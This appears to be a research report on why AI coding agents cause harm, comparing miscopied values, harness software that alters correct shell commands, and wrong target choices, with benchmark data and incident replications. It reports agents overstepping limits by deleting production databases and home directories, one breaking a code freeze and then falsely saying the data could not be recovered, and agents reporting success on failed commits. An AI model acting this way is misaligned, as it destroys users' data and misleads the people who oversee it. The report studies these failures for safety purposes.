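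In some runs, the agent saw a value that rounds to the right option but gives a wrong one if the extra digits are cut off. When the agent had to open a file to read the report, GPT-5.2 chose the cut-off value in 26 of 35 such runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. The GPT models chose the wrong option more often when it matched the first digits of the printed number exactly (72%) than when the two were in different notation (39%), which suggests that they were matching digits instead of doing the arithmetic.

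Telling the agents to round correctly did not help: GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated value in 17 of 25 cases. Telling them to answer from the simulator's report helped, because the report already had the right number of digits. With that instruction, agents that had seen the correct value answered correctly about 99% of the time. For a payment tool, the equivalent would be for software to round the amount before passing it to the model.

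Cutting off digits changes a value by less than one unit in the last place kept, which is under a cent in a payment to two decimal places. The questions were designed so that the answer depended on that last digit. Mistaking the unit does far more damage, since treating cents as dollars multiplies a payment by 100. None of the tests described here measured how often agents confuse units, but agents can get amounts badly wrong in practice, as in the $441,000 wallet transfer discussed later.

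### A limit of 50 deletions

Suppose an agent is allowed to delete at most 50 old log files. It deletes them in batches, estimates the number of files in each batch from the list of names, and tracks the running total without writing it down. The batches below are invented, but they contain one mistake that Qwen 2.5 32B tends to make, which is answering 14 for a list of 15.

| Batch | Files deleted | Model's count | Model's total | True total |
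|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 26 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 38 | 39 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 50 | 51 |

The agent counts exactly as many deletions as it was allowed, but it has deleted 51 files. Every path was correct and no command returned an error. If compaction after the third batch had kept only the note "38 files deleted", the agent would also have lost the file names it needed to correct the total.

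Keeping a running total adds another difficulty. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test in which a model looks up numbers in a list and adds them to a sum over many turns. Models were much more accurate when they only looked up numbers or only added them than when they did both.

A program needs only a few lines to keep the same limit:

```
if deleted + len(batch) > 50:
    refuse the batch
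else:
    delete the batch
    deleted = deleted + len(batch)
```

After three batches, `deleted` is 39. The fourth batch would bring it to 51, so the program blocks it, and the agent has to leave out at least one file. The limit holds however badly the model counts, as long as neither the agent nor a restart can reset the counter. The program also has to count files instead of commands, because a single `rm -rf` can delete a folder of thousands of files. A later section covers how well such checks on the number of affected items work.

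No published study appears to have shown an agent breaching a safety limit because it miscounted, or to have measured how often this happens. The tests above show that models give wrong numbers, but it is an inference that these errors lead agents to breach limits.

The nearest evidence comes from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which tested whether agents obey a rule against moving locked files while the locks change. Agents that acted without reasoning broke the rule increasingly often as an episode went on. This happened even with files whose status had never changed, where Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 12.8% of attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in 10.1%. With reasoning, the figures fell to at most 0.4% and 1.7%. The agents had to remember which files were locked, not how many they had moved, and both models are small, so these figures don't show how often a stronger agent would exceed a deletion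 limit.

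## The second explanation: software changes a correct command

A command can contain a typo that the model didn't make. In the forum thread *Commands failing due to truncated start*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that 10% to 50% of the agent's shell commands on Windows lost their first couple of characters and failed. The agent didn't notice the missing characters and tried other approaches. The user doesn't identify the cause, but anyone who saw only the broken command would probably blame the model.

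Yang and colleagues argue that many apparent model errors arise after the model has finished writing. To test for this, they determine what action the model's text specifies under the rules of the shell named in the tool's description, then compare it with the action that reaches the program. If the two differ, software changed the call.

The test doesn't depend on what the user wanted, so choosing the wrong server doesn't count as a changed call, and neither does a command written for the wrong shell. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an agent that joined two commands with `&&`, which works in Bash but not in the user's version of PowerShell, a Windows shell. The shell rejected exactly what the model had written, so this was a model error.

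### How a command loses its quotation marks

The following command asks Node, a program that runs JavaScript, to print the word "test":

`node -e 'console.log("test")'`

It works in PowerShell 7.6.1. In PowerShell 5.1 it fails with the message that `test` is not defined, as kaluchi (2026), in *fix(core): prefer pwsh.exe over Windows PowerShell 5.1*, showed by running it in both. The five hand-overs that Yang and colleagues count show where the quotation marks go:

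1. The model's command arrives at the harness inside a structured message, in which a backslash precedes each double quotation mark. The harness removes these backslashes and recovers the model's text.
2. A part of the harness called the wrapper starts PowerShell and gives it the text.
3. PowerShell parses the text. The single quotation marks tell it to take everything between them literally, so the argument for Node is `console.log("test")`, as the model intended.
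4. PowerShell starts Node. On Windows, a new program receives its arguments as one line of text and splits that line itself. PowerShell 5.1 doesn't protect the inner quotation marks on this line, so Node's start-up code treats them as punctuation and drops them. What remains is `console.log(test)`.
5. Node reads the argument as JavaScript. Without quotation marks, `test` is the name of a variable, and no such variable exists.

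The error message refers to the agent's own code, which was correct. kaluchi proposed that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI use the newer PowerShell wherever a user has installed it. An automated rule twice closed the proposal, which was still unmerged in mid-May 2026.

Lost quotation marks are one of four kinds of change that Yang and colleagues describe.

| Change | What the model writes | What arrives |
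|---|---|---|
| Lost quotation marks | `console.log("test")` | `console.log(test)` |
| Text expanded again | the literal text `%PATH%`, for a Windows batch file | the computer's list of program folders |
| Truncation | several lines, for the Windows shell cmd.exe | the first line |
| Dropped or split arguments | an empty value, or one that contains a space | no argument, or two |

Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, cuts off a quoted argument after 8,186 characters. It also merges two backslashes in a row into one, which matters because programs often use a double backslash to stand for a single one.

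Tools that don't use a shell can alter values too. Yang and colleagues tested 22 servers that offer tools to agents through a common protocol called MCP, and 10 of them changed a call. On Windows, one of these servers received the file name `a:b`, wrote the content into a hidden data stream attached to the file `a`, and reported success.

### How often commands changed in real sessions

Running the recorded commands again would be unsafe, so Yang and colleagues kept each harness's way of starting the shell but replaced the program that would have executed the command with one that only reports what it received. They used the receiver's own parser to decide whether a difference mattered, because two different texts can mean the same thing. A plain comparison of the texts wrongly flagged 15 of 35 harmless differences.

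The main data are the previously mentioned 47,828 shell calls from one company, which Claude Code and Codex made on Windows. The team looked for changes among the "exposed" calls, which they selected by their text. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a double backslash or a heredoc (a block of text embedded in a command), or if it is at least 1,000 characters long. A PowerShell call is exposed if it starts another program with a fixed argument that is empty or contains a space, a backslash or a double quotation mark.

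| Route | Exposed calls | Changed calls | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code through Git Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code through PowerShell 5.1 | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex through PowerShell 5.1 | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| Total | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The 12.0% in the first row applies only to exposed calls. The 1,199 changed calls make up 2.5% of all 47,828 calls. Claude Code's Bash route changed 67.0% of calls with a double backslash and every call of at least 8,000 characters, but no call outside the exposed group.

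Of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) returned no error. All 11 calls that lost their end in this part of the test failed visibly, so the 80.7% applies only to merged backslashes and not to changed calls in general. It also doesn't measure harm, since a search that silently finds nothing because its pattern lost a backslash deletes no files.

One changed call in 40 is far more than the rate at which strong models miscopy short, isolated strings. But software changes and copying errors affect different text. An identifier like `acct_7H9j3` has no spaces, quotation marks or backslashes for a parser to misread. The four kinds of change can remove, split, expand or cut text, but none of them would turn `run-1047` into `run-1407`. If two digits have swapped places, the model more likely miscopied the name or chose the wrong folder.

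### Most syntax errors came from the software

In the same sessions, 426 calls failed because Bash or Python couldn't parse the code. Yang and colleagues first checked whether the model's own text was valid. If it was, they delivered it again through the harness to see whether it arrived unchanged.

| Source of the parse error | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software between the model and the program | 306 | 72% |
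| The model's own text | 84 | 20% |
| A further interpreter started by the command | 36 | 8% |

Truncation caused 253 of the 306 software errors. In 231 of the 306 cases, the command would have arrived intact with the shortest wrapper that Claude Code generates, but the session used a longer one. The longer wrapper's extra text presumably pushed many commands over the length limit. The count of 1,199 changed calls is based on the shortest wrapper, so it is probably too low.

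The automated judge described earlier, which read only the log, missed all 56 software failures in its sample of 102 failures. The method that inspects each hand-over identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one of the other 46 failures to the software. The judge ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, and a current one might do better.

Neither result shows how often software causes agents' mistakes in general. The annotators' sample was drawn separately from each of the method's verdicts, so 56 of 102 is not an estimate of the overall share. The 426 calls include only code that wouldn't parse. A command with a miscopied folder name still parses, so it wouldn't be counted.

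Another experiment shows more directly how a software fault can look like a copying error. Yang and colleagues asked 13 models to save a code change in Git, a version control system, with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command. The harness then attached the command to PowerShell's own command line, and Git saved the intended message in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs the agent reported success anyway. Someone who compared the instruction with the saved message might conclude that the models can't copy text.

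When a changed call does produce an error, the agent tends to rewrite a command that was already right. In the company's sessions, agents recovered from 162 of the 306 failures by retrying, which took two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after retrying and never retried the other 114.

### The effect of one extra parsing step

The company's sessions show that commands do get changed in practice, but the sessions differ in their commands, models and routes. QuoteBench isolates a single cause. Li and colleagues built its 56 tasks from 14 kinds of operation, such as writing a file or renaming several. Each kind has one version with ordinary text and three with awkward characters. In one of the harder tasks, the model has to write a file containing the literal text `$(pwd)`, which Bash would normally replace with the name of the current folder.

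The model writes one command for each task. The team stores the command and runs it twice, once directly and once inside the double quotation marks of another Bash command. Because the text is the same both times, any difference in the outcome must come from the extra parsing step. Applied to the deletion example, the second run would look like this:

`bash -c "rm -rf /data/atlas/run-1047 /data/atlas/run-1074 "/data/atlas/old exports""`

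The outer shell takes the quotation mark before `/data/atlas/old` as the end of the quoted text, not as the start of a path. The space after `old` then separates two arguments. The inner shell therefore runs

`rm -rf /data/atlas/run-1047 /data/atlas/run-1074 /data/atlas/old`

and `exports` is no longer part of the command. As in the earlier example, `old` disappears without an error.

All eight model configurations scored lower with the extra step, by between 55.4 and 73.2 percentage points. The table shows four of the eight. In the last column, the models had information about the extra step before they wrote their commands.

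| Model | Direct | Same commands, extra step | New commands, extra step disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

Of the 415 stored commands that worked when the team ran them directly, 292 failed with the extra step. Even tasks with no awkward characters in their text lost 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models use quotation marks and dollar signs in routine commands.

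The wrapper in this test deliberately inserts the command without escaping it. When Li and colleagues escaped the command properly or put it in a script file, every result matched the direct run. But real routes can have the same fault. The team also sent the stored commands through ssh, a program for running commands on another machine, without escaping them. The losses were identical for seven of the eight configurations and nearly identical for the eighth.

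Six of the eight configurations regained 30.4 to 60.7 points when told about the extra step. But commands adapted to that step did badly on the direct route, where GPT-5.6-sol's success rate fell from 94.6% to 55.4%. So even a strong model depends on an accurate description of the route, and a wrong one can break commands that would otherwise have worked.

QuoteBench measures the damage from an extra parsing step, not how often agents encounter one. Li and colleagues chose the tasks after reading 34 public reports in full. In 17 of these, a command constructed by the model went wrong, and five of the 17 involved a second parser. Another 10 of the 34 reports described harness failures. Responsibility is less clear when the model itself writes an ssh command that contains another command, because getting both layers of quotation marks right is then part of the model's task.

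### Bugs that need both the model and the harness

Some failures can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 well-discussed bug reports about Codex, Gemini CLI and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI, and found 255 bugs that appeared only when the model produced a particular output and the harness handled it badly. The largest group was silent errors, with 108 bugs.

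In one report about Gemini CLI, the model wrote a valid message for a code change that had some text between backticks. The harness passed the message through a shell, which treats text between backticks as a command to run. The shell removed that text from the message. The bug would not have occurred if the model had avoided backticks or the harness had bypassed the shell.

Users and developers often disagreed about where to fix such bugs. In 168 of the 255 cases, users blamed the harness or submitted a change to it. Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed 39 to the model. In 116 cases, they responded without settling on either. The most common trigger was a model that ignored its instructions (67 cases), followed by unexpected tool arguments (62), so software wasn't always the main problem.

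*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers a wider range of bugs, 3,864 in total, in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It traces 6.8% of them to how the tools execute and parse commands and about 10% to the model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues cite 25.0% for command execution problems from the same study, possibly because they count symptoms instead of root causes. All these figures are percentages of reported bugs, so none gives an error rate per call. Silent changes are likely to be underreported, since users may never notice them.

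### Delivering the command through a channel that nothing parses

Each parsing step removes some quotation marks or backslashes, so the right number depends on the command's route. Adding more may therefore not fix the problem. When Yang and colleagues introduced 30 faults into a working route, quoting every argument again fixed only three.

Their own repair, INTACT, avoids the parsing step that causes the change. For Git Bash, it saves the command to a file and has the shell run that file. For PowerShell, it can encode the whole command in letters and digits that pass through the wrapper unchanged. If no safe channel exists, INTACT refuses the call and reports to the agent what it didn't run and why. It refuses multi-line commands for cmd.exe, which would otherwise run only the first line.

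The team tested INTACT on pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text. In each pair, the agent had completed the harmless version and failed the other. For 173 of these failures, the record contained a changed call. The team replayed the same actions with the faulty step repaired, and 137 (79.2%) succeeded. As a control, they did the same for 187 failures without a changed call, and none succeeded.

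Of the 36 tasks that still failed, 22 failed at an action that no software had changed. In another 12, the agent had already given up because of a misleading error message. The last two used a construct that INTACT doesn't support.

The 79.2% is not the share of all agent failures that INTACT would prevent. Fewer than half of the 360 failed pairs contained a changed call, and Yang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke such changes.

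One route altered commands at two successive steps and caused 69 of the failures. Repairing only the later step fixed none of them, and repairing only the earlier step fixed 31. With both repairs, all 69 tasks succeeded. A developer who fixes one quoting bug and sees little improvement may therefore have fixed a real fault while a second one still alters the commands.

INTACT also ran in the company's live sessions. It delivered all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed and typically added four milliseconds to each call it handled. Because INTACT replaces the text sent to the shell, the harness has to apply its permission rules to the original command, not the replacement.

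Permission checks can also parse a command incorrectly, because the guard has to predict how the shell will parse it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that a harness run a command without approval only if the guard parses every character exactly as the shell will. It adds that its own harness doesn't yet meet this standard.

### Changes on Linux, and how much harm they do

The problem is much smaller on Linux, where a program receives its arguments as separate pieces of text, so nothing has to join them into one line and split them again. Yang and colleagues found no changed calls where the harness passed the command to its shell as a single argument. This held for 1,779 test calls through four harnesses, 4,012 calls by nine developers and 161,214 Codex calls from outside contributors.

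Linux harnesses that process a command before it runs can still damage it. Terminus-2 types commands into an interactive Bash session, as a person would, so a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. Bash changed 186 of 245 batches of keystrokes that contained one of these hazards.

Claude Code has had faults that its users don't describe as specific to Windows. Anthropic's release notes mention a fix for a bug that garbled exclamation marks in piped commands, which pass one program's output to another. *claude bash fix*, a user's repair script, lists reports that Claude Code inserted `< /dev/null` into commands, sometimes inside quoted text.

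Even on Windows, the 10.0% rate may be specific to one company. In sessions from two outside developers, software changed 7 of the 657 exposed calls, or about 1%. Of all 1,921 calls from these developers, 0.4% changed, compared with 2.5% at the company. Kaluchi's comparison of PowerShell 5.1 and 7 shows that the shell version also matters.

Whether software changes a dangerous command depends on the route the command takes to the shell. The path `"/data/atlas/old exports"` has a space but no double backslash, so Claude Code's Bash route would deliver it intact even on Windows. The coding agent Aider attaches commands to PowerShell's command line, which can remove the quotation marks and split the path at the space. In a test, this route changed 737 of one model's 1,165 calls, 662 of them at a value with a space.

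The usual result is a failed program, a garbled message or a wasted retry. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the changed calls deleted, sent or paid for something the user hadn't approved. Their 2.5% is the error rate per call in the expected-harm calculation, but the share of changed calls that reach a real, unintended target is unknown. Severe cases seem possible. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user suspects that a chain of shells turned a correct deletion command into one that emptied the workspace. The user inferred this cause, and OpenAI's reply doesn't confirm it.

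## The third explanation: the agent chooses the wrong target and spells it correctly

In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` against the wrong system and deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. The command was spelled correctly. It contains no path, account number or amount, so the model had no exact value to miscopy, and nothing suggests that software changed the command before it ran.

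According to the third explanation, most harm from agents comes from decisions they carry out accurately. The agent lacks a fact about its surroundings, has more authority than its task needs, or misjudges a risk.

### Two deletions without a typo

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. It keeps a record of the resources it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that record. What the command deletes therefore depends on which state file is in place. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how the wrong one got there:

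1. Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran DataTalks.Club. Claude advised keeping the two apart, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. With no record of any existing resources, Terraform began to create duplicates.
3. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent looked them up with Amazon's command-line tool and started deleting them.
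4. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent put it in place of the current one, so Terraform's record now described the production system.
5. The agent then announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it continue, believing that the command would remove only the duplicates.

The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. Amazon found a remaining snapshot and restored the data a day later. In the third step, the agent had to pick out individual resources, and Grigorev mentions no wrong deletion there. The damage came from a command that named no resource. Grigorev accepts the blame for letting an agent run such commands, and Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop.

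In the other well-known case, from July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that a freeze on all changes was in force, and the AI Incident Database adds that the agent had been told repeatedly not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases.

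The Replit agent broke a rule, and could also reach production data from development work. None of these accounts mentions a misspelled name. The agent said it had panicked when its queries returned no results. But it also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, so its explanation deserves little weight.

### Testing the cause that a report names

An incident report can be wrong about the cause. Wang and colleagues mention a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Wang and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents and compared each with the most detailed source available. They corrected details in 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model name, and found two records that their sources contradicted.

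Their method, ROGUE-AI, tests a report's causal claim with an experiment. The claim has five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, the agent's action and the resulting harm. The team builds the environment twice, offline and with invented data. One copy contains the hazard, and the other, the matched control, lacks only the hazard. Current models then attempt the task in both copies, and the team compares the results:

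**effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it**

In the Replit replication, the user asks the agent to fix a broken search function during a code freeze. The project includes a text file with a note that the tests and the live site share a database. The tests begin by recreating one of that database's tables, so an agent that runs them to check its fix deletes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

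As a check on the comparison, a scripted reckless agent must cause the harm in the copy with the hazard and not in the control. The two copies may differ only in the hazard, and neither may contain a rule, hint or pressure that the original report lacks. Language models build the replications, and a model from another vendor reviews each one. Ordinary code checks the final files, database rows, payments or messages for harm, because agents misreport what they did.

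The models deleted the production records in about half of the Replit sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. This shows that a shared database is enough to produce such a deletion. The result can't prove that the same thing happened in July 2025, because the team tested newer models and had no access to Replit's logs.

The DataTalks.Club deletion was harder to reproduce. Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran through a version with an old state file three times without deleting anything they shouldn't have. No model repeated the deletion in a second version, built for agents that manage cloud systems. Wang and colleagues suspect that such replications lack the conversation that led up to the harmful command. Grigorev's first-hand account is better evidence of what caused the deletion than the replication is.

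### A wrong target in 23 of 72 harmful incidents

Of the 253 incidents, 199 qualified for replication. In 72 of these, an agent had caused harm in the real world, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. The rest were mostly attacks that researchers had demonstrated on a product. Two models labelled the main cause of each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. Four causes that need no attacker account for 61 of the 72 harmful incidents:

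| Main cause | Meaning | Share of the 199 | Share of the 72 with real harm | Harm in replications with the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 | 17–21% |
| Unchecked authority | took a high-impact step that people would normally confirm or limit | 27 | 21 | 29–44% |
| Goal overreach | went outside its task to reach its goal | 27 | 10 | 21–45% |
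| Instruction disregard | broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 8 | 7 | 0–30% |

The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among five current models. In the wrong-target controls, no model caused any harm.

The wrong-target label doesn't record whether the agent spelled the target correctly. The DataTalks.Club deletion gets this label, and so would an agent that miscopied `run-1047` and deleted `run-1407`. The 23 incidents are therefore an upper limit on the number of copying and counting errors among the harmful incidents in this catalogue, and the true number could be far lower.

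It is hard to tell how much lower, because the paper doesn't divide the label into paths, recipients and amounts. Coding agents account for 21 of the 25 wrong-target incidents, which suggests that most involve environments, databases or files. Payment agents and personal assistants account for one each. Wang and colleagues don't attribute any incident they discuss by name to a misspelled path or identifier. The only one of these that involves a wrong number is a $441,000 wallet transfer. They reconstructed it as a mistake about units, but the agent's builder, pashpashpash, blames memory lost when a session restarted in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

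For the third explanation, the other 49 harmful incidents are at least as important as the 23. The labellers gave these 49, about two thirds of the total, a main cause other than a wrong path, recipient or amount, so perfect copying would have prevented few of them, if any. The labels aren't exact, however. Another model relabelled all 72 incidents without seeing the first labels and chose the same cause in 55.

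The catalogue also can't be used to compare wrong choices with changed calls, because it includes only incidents that resulted from an action the agent chose, and it excludes failures of the vendor's own infrastructure. An incident in which the harness stripped the quotation marks from a correct command might not have qualified.

A larger collection also contains few signs of miscopying. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues that users had filed about coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. Each failure could have several contributing factors. In 244 cases the agent gave a user's constraint too little priority, as when a developer allowed only additions to the code and the agent changed a configuration file anyway. In 141 it treated something sensitive, such as a file of passwords, as ordinary. In 136 it acted on false beliefs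 about the system.

None of the seven factors Al Hasan and Biswas describe is miscopying or miscounting. In the closest incident, an agent kept inventing the path of a user's home directory, but the paths didn't exist. In another, a software fault in a writing tool corrupted characters by stripping some of their bytes. Al Hasan and Biswas inferred the factors from complaints that rarely included a full record of the session, so they could have classified a miscopied name under another factor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of incident reporting, which relies on public data and so leaves out an agent's written reasoning.

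Both collections also depend on what people notice and publish. A company will notice if it loses its database, but a refund sent to a neighbouring account may never be reported publicly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events, 92 of them failures without an adversary, and warns that such counts can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

### The same situations keep producing the harm

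Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of the five models three times in every condition. Across all replications, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

In the ten replications that concern wrong targets, the rate was 17% to 21%. Every session contained a trap modelled on a known accident, so these figures don't show how often an agent picks the wrong target in its ordinary tasks. They are also averages across the ten replications, which may have had very different rates. For example, two replications that always fail and eight that never do would average 20%.

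Longer tests suggest that many replications behave in this all-or-nothing way. The team ran 15 replications, with various causes, at least 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Five never led to harm, including the Replit deletion and the wallet transfer. Seven led to harm in at least 27 of 30 sessions, including a cleanup script that reached the user's home directory and a deletion that followed links into other folders. The other three fell in between.

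Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, differences between the labelled causes explain 18%, and differences between the five models explain only 2%. Harm depended far more on what an agent found in its environment and what its task required than on which model it ran on. If the harm came from models occasionally writing a wrong character, it should instead appear now and then in many replications, and mostly with the least accurate models.

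The 2% would probably be higher with a wider range of models. The five main models never caused harm in 51 of the replications, but older or weaker models caused harm in 23 of these with the same set-up. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, repeated the wallet transfer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the team tested separately, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the main five.

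Whether an incident repeats also depends on the details of the replication, which makes any single result less certain. When GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm at a similar overall rate in both sets. But only six of the 11 incidents had the same outcome, repeated or not, in both versions.

### Replaying the harmful step

A matched control shows that a hazard leads to harm, but not why the agent failed to avoid it. To find out, Wang and colleagues cut off 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose the next step five times with everything unchanged. Then, for each kind of edit, they changed one thing, such as the wording of the task, and had the model choose five more times.

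An edit counted as revealing a cause only if the model repeated the harm in at least three of five unedited attempts and the edit cut that rate at least in half, with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals. The effect also had to be absent when a neutral note of the same length was put in the same place. With only five edited and five unedited attempts, the intervals separate only if the harm drops from five in five to zero, so the test probably misses weaker causes.

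| Finding | Sessions | Basis for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The task asked for the step | 63 | removing the request, or the pressure behind it, halves the harm |
| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 | a warning halves the harm, whether in the first or the last tool output before the step |
| The agent needed the rule from the user | 32 | repeating the rule in the user's message halves the harm |
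| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 | the harm recurs in at least four of five attempts, and no edit halves it |
| Rare slip | 14 | the harm recurs in fewer than three of five attempts and in none of three more |

The table leaves out four less common causes, and a session can appear in more than one of the first three rows. In 118 sessions, at least one edit removed the harm. In 94 of these, the task instructions included the harmful step, the agent had never seen the hazard, or both. Another 34 of the 208 sessions fit none of the study's categories.

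The test behind "never saw the hazard" shows only that a clear warning would have changed the agent's choice. The evidence may already have been in the conversation. GPT-5.6-sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had read a tool output that showed the hazard before it acted. The agent did not name the hazard beforehand in any of the 164 sessions, although in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

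One replication involves files that a Mac has moved to Apple's iCloud storage, leaving empty placeholders on the disk. The agent copies the placeholders to a new folder and deletes the originals, which loses the contents. Both Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in all three of their runs. The agent can copy every path correctly and still destroy the files, because it treats the placeholders as complete files.

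The rare slips are the sessions in this data that most resemble chance copying errors. A model that miscopied `run-1047` as `run-1407` by chance would most likely write it correctly on every replay. Only 14 of the 208 sessions, about 7%, fit this pattern, nine of them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even these may not involve a wrong character, since any decision a model makes inconsistently can fall into the same group.

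A copying error doesn't have to be random, though. One caused by the text itself, like Qwen3-8B's misspelling of the Korean path, would probably recur on replay, so it wouldn't count as a rare slip. It could instead be counted among the sessions in which the agent supposedly saw the hazard and acted anyway, because a warning wouldn't help the model spell the path. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the labels alone don't rule it out.

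### What the replications can't detect

The replications are good at finding mistakes that agents make often in a particular situation, but poorly suited to finding rare ones. Suppose a model writes one wrong value in every 10,000 actions. The median session lasted between 3 and 12 turns, depending on the model. Even with 12 actions per session, three runs contain only 36 actions, and the chance of seeing even one wrong value is about 0.4%. The ten wrong-target replications include roughly 150 sessions with the hazard across the five models, or 1,800 actions. This raises the chance to about 16%, and the wrong value would still have to match something that exists. A company whose agents take a million such actions would get about 100 wrong values.

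A replication that ends after a dozen turns also contains far fewer similar paths for a model to confuse than the long working sessions Yang and colleagues recorded.

The absence of harm in the wrong-target controls doesn't show that models copy targets correctly, because the team designed each control so that even a reckless agent couldn't cause the harm. In the Replit control, the tests can't touch the production records, however carelessly the agent runs them. A low rate of harm there confirms that the control works but gives no information about spelling. Even if harm had been possible, the 600 harmless control sessions in the repeated runs would still be compatible with a harm rate of up to about 1 in 200.

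The method also needs a hazard that the team can include in one environment and leave out of another, and a random copying error has no such hazard. If someone rebuilt the deletion of `run-1407`, the incident version would contain two folders with similar names and the control would contain two with different names. Strong models would almost certainly copy the name correctly in all three runs of both versions. The replication would then count as not reproduced, which only puts an upper bound of 11% to 20% on the harm rate.

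A real incident caused by a slip would thus be among the failed replications. After repairs and further tests with other models, 12 of the 108 remained in this group, seven of them destructive actions or cloud operations. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to missing details about what the agent had read and done before the harmful command. That is plausible, since the reports describe little of the earlier session, but a one-off copying error would also have led to a failed replication.

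## What incident reports show about the three explanations

If a replication can't reveal a one-off slip, the best remaining evidence is the exact text of the damaging command, which a reader can compare character by character with what the user wanted. The ten incidents below allow this comparison to varying degrees.

| Date and agent | Exact value | Reported loss | Where the error most likely arose |
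|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Gemini CLI | path of a folder that didn't exist | all moved files but one | the agent missed a failed command |
| October 2025, Claude Code | a deletion that began at `/` | every file the user owned | unknown |
| November 2025, Claude Code | `~` | the home directory | right name, wrong notation |
| December 2025, Claude Code | `~/` | the home directory | in the model's command, as a slip or a choice |
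| February 2026, Lobstar Wilde | 52,439,283 tokens | about $441,000 at market prices | the agent misunderstood its balance |
| April 2026, Cursor | a volume identifier beginning `3d2c42fb` | a production database | the agent chose a destructive fix |
| July 2026, Codex | `$HOME` | home directories | the name didn't refer to what the agent thought |
| August 2026, Claude Opus 5 | `/c/Users/harih/` | a Windows user profile | probably the choice of target |
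| September 2026, Claude Code | paths that led through links | 48,218 files | the agent took links for real folders |
| Undated, Claude in Antigravity | a folder named `[id]` | a whole web app | unknown |

None of the ten has been shown to be a copying error, though a slip is still possible in the December, August and `[id]` cases. The values also differ from the long account numbers that worry engineers such as Pan. Most are short symbols or ordinary paths whose meaning depends on the shell or the disk's contents.

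### Three names for the home directory

On a Unix-style system, a user's own files are in a home directory. A shell abbreviates the directory's path as `~` and stores it in a variable called `HOME`.

In December 2025, the Reddit user LovesWorkin asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository and lost the home directory of a Mac. The user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, gives the command:

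`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

Claude relayed this text from the user's log, which it read after the deletion. The programmer Simon Willison helped spread this interpretation by quoting it on a blog (Willison, 2025).

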